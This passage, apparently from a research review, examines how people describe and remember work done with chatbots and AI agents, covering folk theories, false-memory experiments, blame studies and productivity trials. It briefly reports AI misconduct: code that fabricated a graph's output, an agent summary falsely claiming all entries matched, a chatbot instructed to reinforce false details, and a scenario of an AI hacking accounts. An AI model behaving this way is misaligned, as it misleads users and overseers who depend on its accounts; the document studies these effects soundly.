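Participants explained the replies in three main ways. Some said the system was trying to persuade them. Others said it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared or felt disappointed.

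Participants also disagreed about whom to hold responsible, and their answers varied with the situation. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a reply that gave academic references without showing where they came from, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

Participants all read the same replies, so any disagreement about a reply came from differences between the participants. The researchers wrote the replies, basing them on real incidents, so neither a company's plan nor a model's tendencies produced the exact text. Participants were judging what such a reply would mean if a chatbot gave it. They might assign blame differently if a chatbot had actually misled them.

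People with long experience of chatbots describe them in more than one way. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students for an hour each between May and September 2025. All but one used language models. In the interviews, 28 described the model as a tool, 25 described it in human terms, and 20 switched between the two.

One student called the model "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities", but also referred to it as "he" and thanked it. Another, frustrated by repeated coding errors, had told the model "Please stop doing this", but told the interviewer, "I know that it's not human." Viana and colleagues argue that switching between these views is useful, because thinking of the model as a tool keeps expectations realistic and treating it as a person makes it easier to put up with correcting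 it repeatedly.

If they are right, a user's choice of words doesn't reliably show what the user believes. Someone who says "he ignored me" may give a mechanical explanation a minute later, and a colleague who hears only the first remark could mistake passing frustration for a considered view.

### Half-true beliefs about language models

Beliefs that treat the model as a mere tool can mislead too. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that popular beliefs about these systems usually exaggerate something true. His article analyzes public and scientific debate rather than interviews, so it does not show how many people hold each belief. He stresses that experts hold folk theories as well.

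| Belief | What is true | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Its first stage of training teaches it to predict the next piece of text | Products add further training and tools, and can feed the results of an action into the next step |
| Its output is the average of the internet | It learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text | A particular reply depends on the prompt and the settings |
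| It just memorizes its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | It also recombines what it has learned |
| It remembers everything about the user, or nothing | Chatting does not change the trained model | The product may store information separately |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same internal values that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
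| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It performs many tasks well | Skill at a task does not show that it has human-like beliefs or desires |

The belief about memory matters most for operator accounts, because users often say that a tool "remembered" or "forgot" something. Lin cites research in which users misunderstood what chatbots store and reuse. He distinguishes three kinds of memory. A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Its context is the text it receives while producing a reply, including the conversation so far. External memory is anything the product saves elsewhere, such as notes on a user's preferences.

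A user might say, "I told it last week not to touch the archive folder, and it forgot." If the product saved nothing from last week's conversation, the agent never had the instruction this week. If the product saved a note but did not retrieve it, "forgot" is a reasonable description. If the instruction was in the agent's context when it changed the folder, the agent failed to follow it. All three cases look the same to the user, but each needs a different fix.

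### "Lied", "panicked" and "refused"

Folk theories affect people's accounts partly by changing what they notice. Shi's participants, for example, overlooked flattery because they expected chatbots to be nice. People also draw on folk theories for causes, such as a distant friend to explain a missing post, and for verbs, some of which both describe what a tool did and give a reason for it.

One student interviewed by Viana and colleagues had used ChatGPT to write code for a statistical graph, but the graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in. The student eventually found that the AI had added a function that "generated what it knew I wanted to like see". Reading the code can confirm that the function makes up the output, but not the motive implied by "what it knew I wanted". The model might have produced a graph to please the student, or it might have written placeholder data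 of the kind programmers often use in examples. A colleague wouldn't need to know the reason to decide whether to trust the graph, but would want to know it before trusting the model with other work.

Some verbs imply more than what an agent did. If the analyst with the two ledgers says that her agent "lied" about the entries matching, she reports that it made a false statement, but she also implies that it had information to the contrary and meant to mislead her. A failed comparison in the log just before the message would show that the contrary information was available to the agent. Showing that it meant to mislead her takes more evidence, such as tests of whether it makes the same false report when it has nothing to gain.

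When a user says an AI tool "refused", a listener learns that the user asked for something and did not get it. The model may have generated a reply declining the request, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the agent may have lacked permission to open a file. Only the first resembles a person's refusal, and a user who sees a short error message may not be able to tell which happened.

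"Panicked" is the least informative of the three, because a listener cannot tell whether it describes a burst of commands after an error, a hasty deletion or a string of apologies. Sometimes the user got the word from the agent's own "confession", and the account should then present it as a quotation.

There are still good reasons to use such language, which is often harmless in everyday speech and can also be accurate. Viana and colleagues themselves write that the student's graph "refused to update", and no reader will think the graph had a will of its own. A Michigan farmer told Kempton that once the house was warm enough, "she'll kick off automatically". He spoke of the heating as if it were a person, but his theory of how it worked was correct.

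The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of interpreting behavior the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires. For an AI agent, "it was trying to get the tests to pass" can sum up forty commands and help a listener predict the next one. A list of the commands might be more exact but less useful. Shi and colleagues also suggest that people who deny a chatbot any intentions may be slower to recognize manipulation, although their study did not test this.

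A listener often can't tell whether the speaker means the language literally. The student who thanked the model also explained that it was only mathematics, but a colleague who repeats the story may leave this out. Attributing motives to the model also affects who gets blamed. "It lied to me" directs attention to the model and away from the company that trained it or the operator who did not check. Lin recommends describing what a system can reliably do, without treating fluent language as evidence of beliefs or desires.

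De Santis and Rizzi (2025) argue in *Noosemia* that people attribute minds to AI systems when the output surprises them and they cannot work out what produced it. If so, users would talk about an AI's motives most often when they had little idea what caused its output. De Santis and Rizzi offer no measurements, and their idea came partly from their own experiences with chatbots.

Claims about an agent's goals are easier to justify than claims about its feelings, because people can use a goal to predict what the agent will do and then check whether it does. If an agent keeps changing its approach until the tests pass and then stops, its behavior gives some support to the claim "it was trying to pass the tests." To judge the claim "it panicked," people would first need a description of what the agent did.

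### What interviews can and cannot show

Kempton could call the valve theory wrong because engineers know how thermostats work. Researchers who study social media and chatbots usually have no such standard. When DeVito's participants asked whether their ideas were right, the interviewers said they did not know. Larger samples do not solve this problem. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds from 3,375 people and ran two further studies with more than 1,500 people each. Such surveys can show which beliefs go together and how common they are, but not whether they are true. A user with a poor theory can also be right about what happened, as some were when they complained that a model had become worse.

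An interview can also prompt people to form the theories they report. Kempton's clearest valve theorist, whom he called Bill, first said he was ignorant about thermostats, then described in detail how he thought they worked. When Kempton asked about Bill's parents' furnace, which switched on and off by itself at night, Bill came up with a partial feedback theory to explain it. Seven months later he told Kempton, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me," and thought he had gone back to using his thermostat as before. An investigator who asks an operator why an AI agent deleted a file may likewise get a theory that the operator formed while answering.

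Machine records show what people did but not what they believed. Kempton had automatic recordings from a New Jersey house where the thermostat setting changed at least once an hour whenever someone seemed to be awake. He suspected that the family held a valve theory, but conceded that they might have disagreed about how warm the house should be. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* analysed a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. About a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, so their records gave little evidence of any theory.

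In *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton (1986) combined interviews with thermostat recordings from seven Michigan houses. After one woman's first interview, he expected her recordings to show the heat turned down at set times each day, but the settings jumped between 50 and 86 degrees with no clear daily pattern. When he showed her graphs of her thermostat use, she explained that she turned the dial up high to get the house hot and then turned it down again.

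Jonelle had described the irregular pattern in the first interview, before Kempton saw the recordings. She talked about adjusting the heat when the oven was on, when the children ran in and out, and when visitors filled the house. Kempton missed this until he reread the transcript, and he had taken the case as an example of people's ability to tell interviewers what they expect to hear.

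## Experiments on memory, credit and blame

Kempton could correct his reading of Jonelle's account because he had recordings to compare it with. Experimenters can also set up the events themselves, record who does what, and question people about it later. Several teams have done this for claims about who did which part of a job, like the analyst's "It found the duplicates and I decided to delete them."

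### How people judge where a memory came from

According to the source monitoring framework, developed by the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. A memory of reading something usually includes visual detail, such as where the words were on the page, while a memory of working something out usually includes some trace of the effort. People also use what they remember of the time, the place and their mood.

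When a memory has few such details, people fall back on rougher cues, such as how familiar an idea seems or how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call its fluency. Fluency can mislead people because they tend to take an idea that comes easily for their own. If the analyst remembers puzzling over which invoices to keep, she has a good reason to think the rule was hers. If she remembers only the rule, and it now seems obvious, she may claim it anyway.

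People generally remember material they produced themselves better than material they read, but they can still confuse the two when they are similar. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material from the experimenter, and later misremembered the source of much of it. Chatbots make this confusion likely because they produce fluent text about the user's own problem, which the user can paste into a document and edit.

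### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember what they and a chatbot each contributed. Their 184 participants, all in the United States or Britain, worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem they entered five ideas, each one to three keywords long. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

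The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, was available for half the ideas and half the sentences. The researchers varied the two separately, so people used the chatbot to write up some of their own ideas and wrote up some of the chatbot's ideas by themselves. When people used the chatbot for ideas, they had to paste its text and could delete words but not type new ones. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

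About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether they remembered working on each one. If they did, they chose "on my own" or "with AI support" to describe how they had come up with the idea, did the same for the sentence, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Only 18 people had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of the first.

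| How people had worked | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 92% | 85 | 92% | 86 |
| AI for both | 79% | 79 | 89% | 83 |
| Own idea, AI for the sentence | 64% | 80 | 80% | 83 |
| AI for the idea, own sentence | 38% | 80 | 79% | 83 |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model of the answers. The most striking result is in the last row. When people had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, so they were right only 38% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed at random. Zindulka and colleagues also describe the fall in accuracy from 92% to 38% as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer, which sounds larger but is the same result.

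People also made the opposite mistake. When the chatbot had helped write a sentence about someone's own idea, that person credited the chatbot with contributing to the idea 36% of the time. An operator who misremembers may therefore take too little credit as well as too much.

Confidence hardly varied with accuracy across the four rows. People were about as confident where they were right 38% of the time as where they were right 64% or 79% of the time. Within the last row, they were very slightly more confident when they were wrong. At the end of the session, they also overestimated how many idea sources they had identified correctly, by about 12% on average. For a manager, an employee's confidence that an idea was their own is therefore weak evidence that it was.

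Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember better when they work either with AI throughout or without it. The data also fit a simpler explanation. The second session showed people the sentence but not the keywords, so those who could not remember where the idea came from may have guessed that it came from whoever seemed to have written the sentence. That would raise accuracy when the idea and the sentence had the same source (the first two rows of the table) and lower it when they did not (the last two), even if people remembered the ideas equally well in all four.

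Other results support the same conclusion. A single model of both answers could not reproduce how closely the answers about an idea and its sentence were related. The researchers then modelled the two separately and estimated that people remembered an idea's source for 39% of the items they recognised, and a sentence's source for 62%. People guessed the rest, choosing "on my own" slightly more often for ideas and "with AI support" more often for sentences.

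Many participants also said they had looked for clues in the writing. More than half mentioned style, including British or American spelling. The researchers doubt that such clues explain much, because people in other studies could barely tell AI text from human text. But in those studies people mostly judged strangers' writing, and they probably know their own style better.

People were also wrong about whether they had done the work at all. They said they remembered about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen. This rose to 39% for sentences about a problem they had worked on, even though the researchers had made each of these distinctive with an invented product name, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" for collecting plastic from the sea.

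### From short sentences to long jobs

Each participant in the experiment produced 40 sentences in a little over an hour, and a typical sentence was 26 words long. A professional may spend a week on one report, argue about it with colleagues and return to it many times, which gives her more to remember it by. She may also have chat histories and old drafts to consult, which the participants did not. With software that records who wrote what, she would not have to rely on memory.

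Long jobs can also make the question harder to answer. In the experiment, each idea and sentence had one recorded source. In ordinary work, a user may suggest an approach, have the chatbot improve it, reject half the result and rewrite the rest. Neither "on my own" nor "with AI support" describes that well, and the participants could not answer "both" or "I don't remember". Someone forced to choose will sometimes look mistaken when she is only unsure. Interviewers might hear fewer false claims if they let people say they are unsure.

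The 38% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals misattribute ideas. The pattern of errors is more likely to apply to them, because developing somebody else's idea is a large part of professional work. Suppose the agent proposes deleting the later of each pair of duplicate invoices, and the analyst writes a memo explaining why that is the right policy. She has explained the tool's idea in her own words, as the participants did in the condition where they were least accurate, so a month later she may sincerely say that the policy was hers.

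Someone whose AI agent ran forty commands is unlikely to think that she typed them herself. It is harder to remember who first suggested the plan, chose among the options or noticed the problem. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less when the AI makes decisions by itself, but they did not test this, and they studied only writing. Their participants had no reason to lie, so the results do not apply to people who deliberately hide their use of AI.

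### Can a chatbot plant a memory?

The participants in *The AI Memory Gap* mostly confused the sources of things that had really happened. Other experiments test whether an AI system can make people remember things that did not happen. These experiments build on decades of work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed that the wording of a question can change what witnesses report.

For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One group used an online form, another a chatbot that followed a script, and the third a chatbot that used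 a language model to reply to each answer. A fourth group answered no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

The researchers instructed the third group's chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot confirmed that the camera was there, added that the footage might show the robbers' faces, and praised the person's attention to detail.

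| Group | False details remembered the same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five false details, not of people. On the same day, the language-model group accepted more than three times as many false details as the group with no misleading questions, and was about twice as confident in them. After a week, the ratio of false details accepted had fallen below two because the other group's errors had nearly doubled, with no chatbot involved.

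The scripted chatbot did not distort people's memories significantly more than the form did, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain the result. The language-model chatbot asked the same questions as the other two but responded differently. Chan and colleagues therefore showed that an interviewer who supplies false details and then praises people for accepting them can distort memory. They did not test a chatbot that asks neutral questions.

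A well-designed chatbot can improve people's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam had a chatbot ask witnesses a systematic set of brief questions soon after an event, and the witnesses remembered more in a later interview. Recalling something once can make it easier to recall again, as long as the questions do not add anything false.

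People can also ask a chatbot to fill gaps in their memory. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second video of a robbery and write a witness statement with help from GPT. The study was partly meant to see how people would use an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. Some built on what they remembered, some treated it as a coach, and some asked it for details they might have missed. Those who felt they had understood the event clearly were more inclined to trust its output. The study was small, and because every participant used GPT, it cannot show whether they would have remembered more without it.

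### Reading the agent's summary first

Two experiments come closer to how people normally use AI agents. An operator often watches some of the work, reads the agent's closing summary, and later tells somebody what happened, but the agent seldom interrogates her.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people a news article and then divided them into five groups. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, two discussed it with a chatbot, and one did neither. In each pair, one group got accurate information and the other got some false points as well. The group that talked to the misleading chatbot later remembered more false points as part of the article than any other group did.

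The effect of the misleading summary is less certain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that it increased false memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on the experiment, says the increase was slight and could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

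A larger experiment found a clearer effect. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report of it, which was either accurate or contained errors, and then took memory tests. The errors made participants' memory worse and changed how they viewed the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

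The team tried two safeguards, asking people to look for errors in the report and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. They call these "largely effective" in their journal abstract, but claim only "partial protection" in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Partial protection is the safer assumption for anyone who hopes that a warning to read carefully will be enough.

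The question already matters for police. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes software that drafts a report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer fills in some facts, edits the draft and submits it as the official account. If the draft contains an error and the officer's memory shifts to match it, the officer may later confirm the error in court. The testimony and the report will then seem to support each other, although the error in both came from the software.

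Suppose the analyst notices two unmatched entries as the agent works, then reads in its summary that every entry matched. The experiments suggest that she may later forget the two entries or decide that she misread them, but they do not prove it, because no participant was working with an agent. Participants had read about or watched someone else's conduct, and they had no ledger to reopen. The analyst chose the task and may know the accounts well, which could make her quicker to doubt the summary. She may also trust the agent more than a participant trusts an unfamiliar report, especially if the agent has been right for months.

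If she saw only the summary, she has no memory of the work for it to distort, so asking her to think harder cannot correct a false summary. Asking might help her remember the two unmatched entries if she had noticed them.

### Claiming credit and passing on blame

Even someone who remembers a job accurately has to judge how much of the result was her own work. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Ross and Sicoly asked the husbands and wives in 37 married couples to mark separately how responsible they were for each of 20 household activities. For most activities, the two shares added up to more than the whole, so at least one spouse was claiming too much.

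Vanity can't fully explain this, because couples also overclaimed responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments. Ross and Sicoly proposed that people more easily recall what they did themselves. A husband remembers washing up, but he was out of the room for many of the times his wife did it. The same explanation applies to work done with AI agents. An operator remembers writing the instructions, waiting and correcting the output, but the agent's work consists largely of files and commands she never saw, so she could overstate her share without wanting to impress anyone.

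The wish to look good or feel competent also distorts people's accounts. People tend to take credit for success and blame failure on something else, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. In *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Moon and Nass tested this with people who had worked on a problem with a computer and then learned that the result was good or bad. The computer's messages were written in either a dominant or a submissive style. People were more willing to blame the computer for a failure, and less willing to credit it for a success, when its style differed from their own personality.

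*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the bias's size between human partners. It compared AI agents with 764 people who had played the same game in pairs. Each player chose how far to venture, and going farther offered a larger reward but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and shared the result. After each round, players divided the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1.

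In a game where both players could see each other's choices, the human players showed a modest bias, claiming 0.08 more of the credit for wins than of the blame for losses. Their claims also reflected what they had done, since players who had made the riskier choice accepted more of the blame when the pair was caught than cautious players did. Pairs of AI agents, all running on Llama 3.3, showed the same bias at less than half the size, so an agent's own account of who deserves credit may need some correction too.

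### Paired with an AI

In four studies with 1,801 people in total, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*) found that people put more of the blame on the human when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. This differs from the results above, which suggest that a person who works with an AI would blame it when something goes wrong.

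Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. Some imagined themselves as one of the members, and others judged an employee in that role. The partner was either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but participants did not learn which member had caused it. They then divided responsibility between the person and the partner on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for the person.

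| Who was on the team, and what went wrong | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| The participant: discrimination, first study | 48 | 41 |
| The participant: loans people could not repay | 59 | 48 |
| The participant: discrimination, fourth study | 56 | 45 |
| Somebody else: discrimination, fourth study | 64 | 55 |
| Somebody else: falsified financial information | about 65 | 51 |
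| Somebody else: wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |

In all six comparisons, people assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was human, and the increase was about as large for a minor filing error as for serious misconduct. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this effect is strong enough to overcome the self-serving bias, but their fourth study suggests that the two coexist. People who imagined themselves working with an AI took 8 or 9 points less responsibility than they gave a stranger in the same position. With a human partner, the gap was about 10 points. Having an AI partner raised the human's share whether that human was the participant or a stranger, but barely changed people's leniency towards themselves.

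Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy: people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume that the human had the real choice. In the second study, participants saw the human as having much more freedom than an AI partner, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants answered the questions about freedom after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made. The extent to which people thought the AI had a mind did not explain the result.

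The slider also let participants divide blame only between the human and the software. A participant who thought that software cannot be responsible for anything would have had to move the slider towards the human, because there was no option to blame the bank that bought the software or the company that built it. When Shi and colleagues let people blame the company for a chatbot that posed as a counsellor, most of them did.

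### Who chose the harmful step

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the opposite result with another story about a bank. In the story, a user asked an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking into accounts. Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, and gave the AI 78 and the user 45.

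Unlike the loan scenarios, the story told participants that the AI had chosen the illegal method. In a second study, Carro and Lagnado varied who made that choice. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made almost no further difference.

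This largely reconciles the findings. People blame whoever they think chose the harmful step. When they are told that the AI chose it, they mostly blame the AI. When they aren't told who chose it, as in the loan scenarios, many assume that a human was in charge. Research on robots fits this pattern. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites an experiment in which people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, but blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings.

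Autonomy only partly explains participants' judgments. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI in the same role. When they added the system's developer to the story, participants held the user less responsible, but held the AI no less responsible. The earlier studies they review also had mixed results. For instance, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, but judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

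Whether people did the work or only imagined it also matters. Ross and Sicoly's couples had years of chores and arguments to remember, and the players in the predator game had just made their choices. People in the loan scenarios had done no work that they could recall and overrate. They also risked nothing by accepting blame, whereas a real loan officer might lose her job. Earlier studies found that hospital staff reported faulty equipment much more readily than a colleague's conduct.

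The loan scenarios also dealt only with failure, so the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues don't establish whether people take more of the blame out of modesty or because they see the human as the one who acts. A person who thinks she was in charge because her partner was a machine might accept more of the blame for a bad result and claim more of the credit for a good one. That would fit both the loan results and Ross and Sicoly's finding that people overclaim responsibility for bad things as well as good ones.

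When an agent does damage, how much a listener blames its operator may depend on how the operator describes the instruction. If an analyst whose agent deleted invoices says, "I asked it to clean up the ledger," the agent seems to have chosen the deletion, but if she says, "I told it to delete the duplicates," the choice seems to have been hers. In Carro and Lagnado's second study, a difference of this kind changed the blame assigned to the human by 37 points. The analyst may misremember which instruction she gave, particularly if the agent proposed the deletion and she then repeated it in her own words. Her instruction should still be in the agent's log, where a colleague can read it before deciding whom to blame.

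## Self-reports compared with logs and timed work

Researchers cannot confirm the analyst's last claim, "It saved me a day", from the agent's log. They can test such claims by collecting many jobs, letting people use AI on a randomly chosen half, and timing every job. They can then ask the same people how much time AI saved and compare the answers with the measured times.

### A trial from early 2025

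METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025. AI tools have improved so much since then that the result is out of date as a guide to what they can do. It is still valuable for judging operator accounts, because in 2026 METR knew of no other study that had both asked people how AI affected their work and measured that effect by experiment.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's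 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use AI. They noted how long they worked on each task and usually recorded their screens.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

For a task that needs 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes and later believed it had cut it to 80, but the task actually took 119. With only 246 tasks, chance could have affected the result a lot, and METR puts the plausible range for the slowdown at 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong to believe that AI had saved them time.

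The developers were right, on average, about how long they had worked. Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown twice for the tasks with usable screen recordings, and got 24% from the developers' own time reports and 25% from the length of the recordings, though single reports may be further off. The developers' error was in estimating how long the tasks would have taken without AI, which they never experienced. A developer who knows that a task took 119 minutes, and thinks AI saved 20%, must believe that it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, when it would actually have taken 100.

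### Why the developers could not tell

Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and on average did about eight or nine tasks with AI and seven without. Some tasks took minutes and others took hours, so a 19% difference would have been hidden by much larger differences between the tasks. Even a developer with perfect notes on all 15 or so tasks could not have measured the effect reliably. Becker and colleagues needed all 246 tasks, and a statistical correction for difficulty, to estimate it even within a wide range.

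This explains why the developers did not know the answer, but not why they erred in AI's favour. Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people who cannot observe an effect tend to report the one they find plausible. Consistent with this, the developers' final estimate was close to their forecast. Outsiders also found a time saving plausible. Economists who read a description of the trial predicted that AI would cut working time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers came closer than either group, but they were also wrong about the direction of the effect.

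Developers may also have judged time by effort, so that easier work seemed shorter, but Becker and colleagues did not test this. In the recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They were also idle slightly more often. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so they presumably got something from it besides speed.

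The 24% and 20% figures came from different questions, so the drop is not good evidence that experience had begun to correct the developers. They made their forecasts in minutes for each task. Their later estimate was a single number for the whole trial, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. Developers might have done better if asked after each task, though they would still have had to imagine doing it the other way.

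The developers did have some idea of where AI helped. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and it slowed them most where they had expected the least benefit. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on small subsets of their data, but the pattern suggests that a comparison between tasks, such as "it helped more with the tests than with the redesign", deserves more trust than an estimate of time saved, such as "it saved me 20%".

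A developer's misreport of past Cursor use also affected one of the trial's findings. At first, only one developer appeared to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With this person's tasks included, the estimate for experienced users showed roughly no difference in speed.

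### Better tools and larger claims

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

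Both ranges include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable for another reason. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay away. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such jobs removes the savings the trial was meant to measure, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its figures. It also thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

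The newer tools also made working time harder to report, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the agent's task had taken them. Suppose a developer starts two agents at ten o'clock, answers email, and finds both jobs finished by eleven. She could reasonably report an hour for each job, half an hour for each, or only the ten minutes she spent writing instructions and checking results. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing developers and tasks. It still makes operator accounts less reliable, because working time was what developers had reported well in the first trial.

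Whether AI saves time and whether users can tell how much it saves are separate questions. The slowdown of early 2025 is weak evidence about whether AI saves time today. A developer who now says that it does may be right, but that would not show better judgment than the developers in the first trial had, since they said the same when it was false.

When the effect is larger, people can more easily tell whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down. Someone who finishes in two hours what used to take 20 hardly needs a controlled trial to know that the tool helped. The time saved is still an estimate, and estimating it may get harder, because people who rarely work without AI have fewer recent memories of how long the work takes by hand.

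Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People who correctly report that AI makes them three times as fast may still be producing much less than three times as much useful work. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If it takes her two hours instead of 20, she can truthfully report a tenfold speedup. But if she would never have built it by hand, and her project hardly needs it, AI has added little to the value of her work.

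METR gives several reasons for doubting the answers:

- **Inconsistent answers.** One question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. METR designed another, about a fraction of the value, to give an equivalent answer, so that someone who said "two months" should have said "half". The answers differed noticeably.
- **Low estimates from METR's own staff.** They reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the errors in the 2025 trial, or overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.
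- **Extreme claims.** Seven people put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated it. It had doubts about two more, and too little information on another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.

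The survey's respondents were also an unusual group, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. They estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, although developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI that spring. The two results are compatible because the people and the work were different, and the survey covered value while the trial measured time. But the survey estimate is weaker evidence than the trial, because respondents had to remember their work from a year earlier and imagine doing it without AI.

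### Time reports from memory

The developers in the first trial reported their hours under conditions that favoured accuracy. Each task had a beginning and an end, they wrote down the time for each one, and they knew that a recording existed. People who estimate from memory how long they use a device are much less accurate.

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies …*, gathered studies that both logged people's use of phones, social media and other digital media and asked them about it. Across 44 studies with about 52,000 participants, the correlation between the reports and the logs was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring that gives 0.14, so the reports accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in logged use.

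Parry and colleagues also made 49 comparisons between the average self-report and the average log. The self-report was within 5% of the log in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Individual reports were probably further off, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate in a group average.

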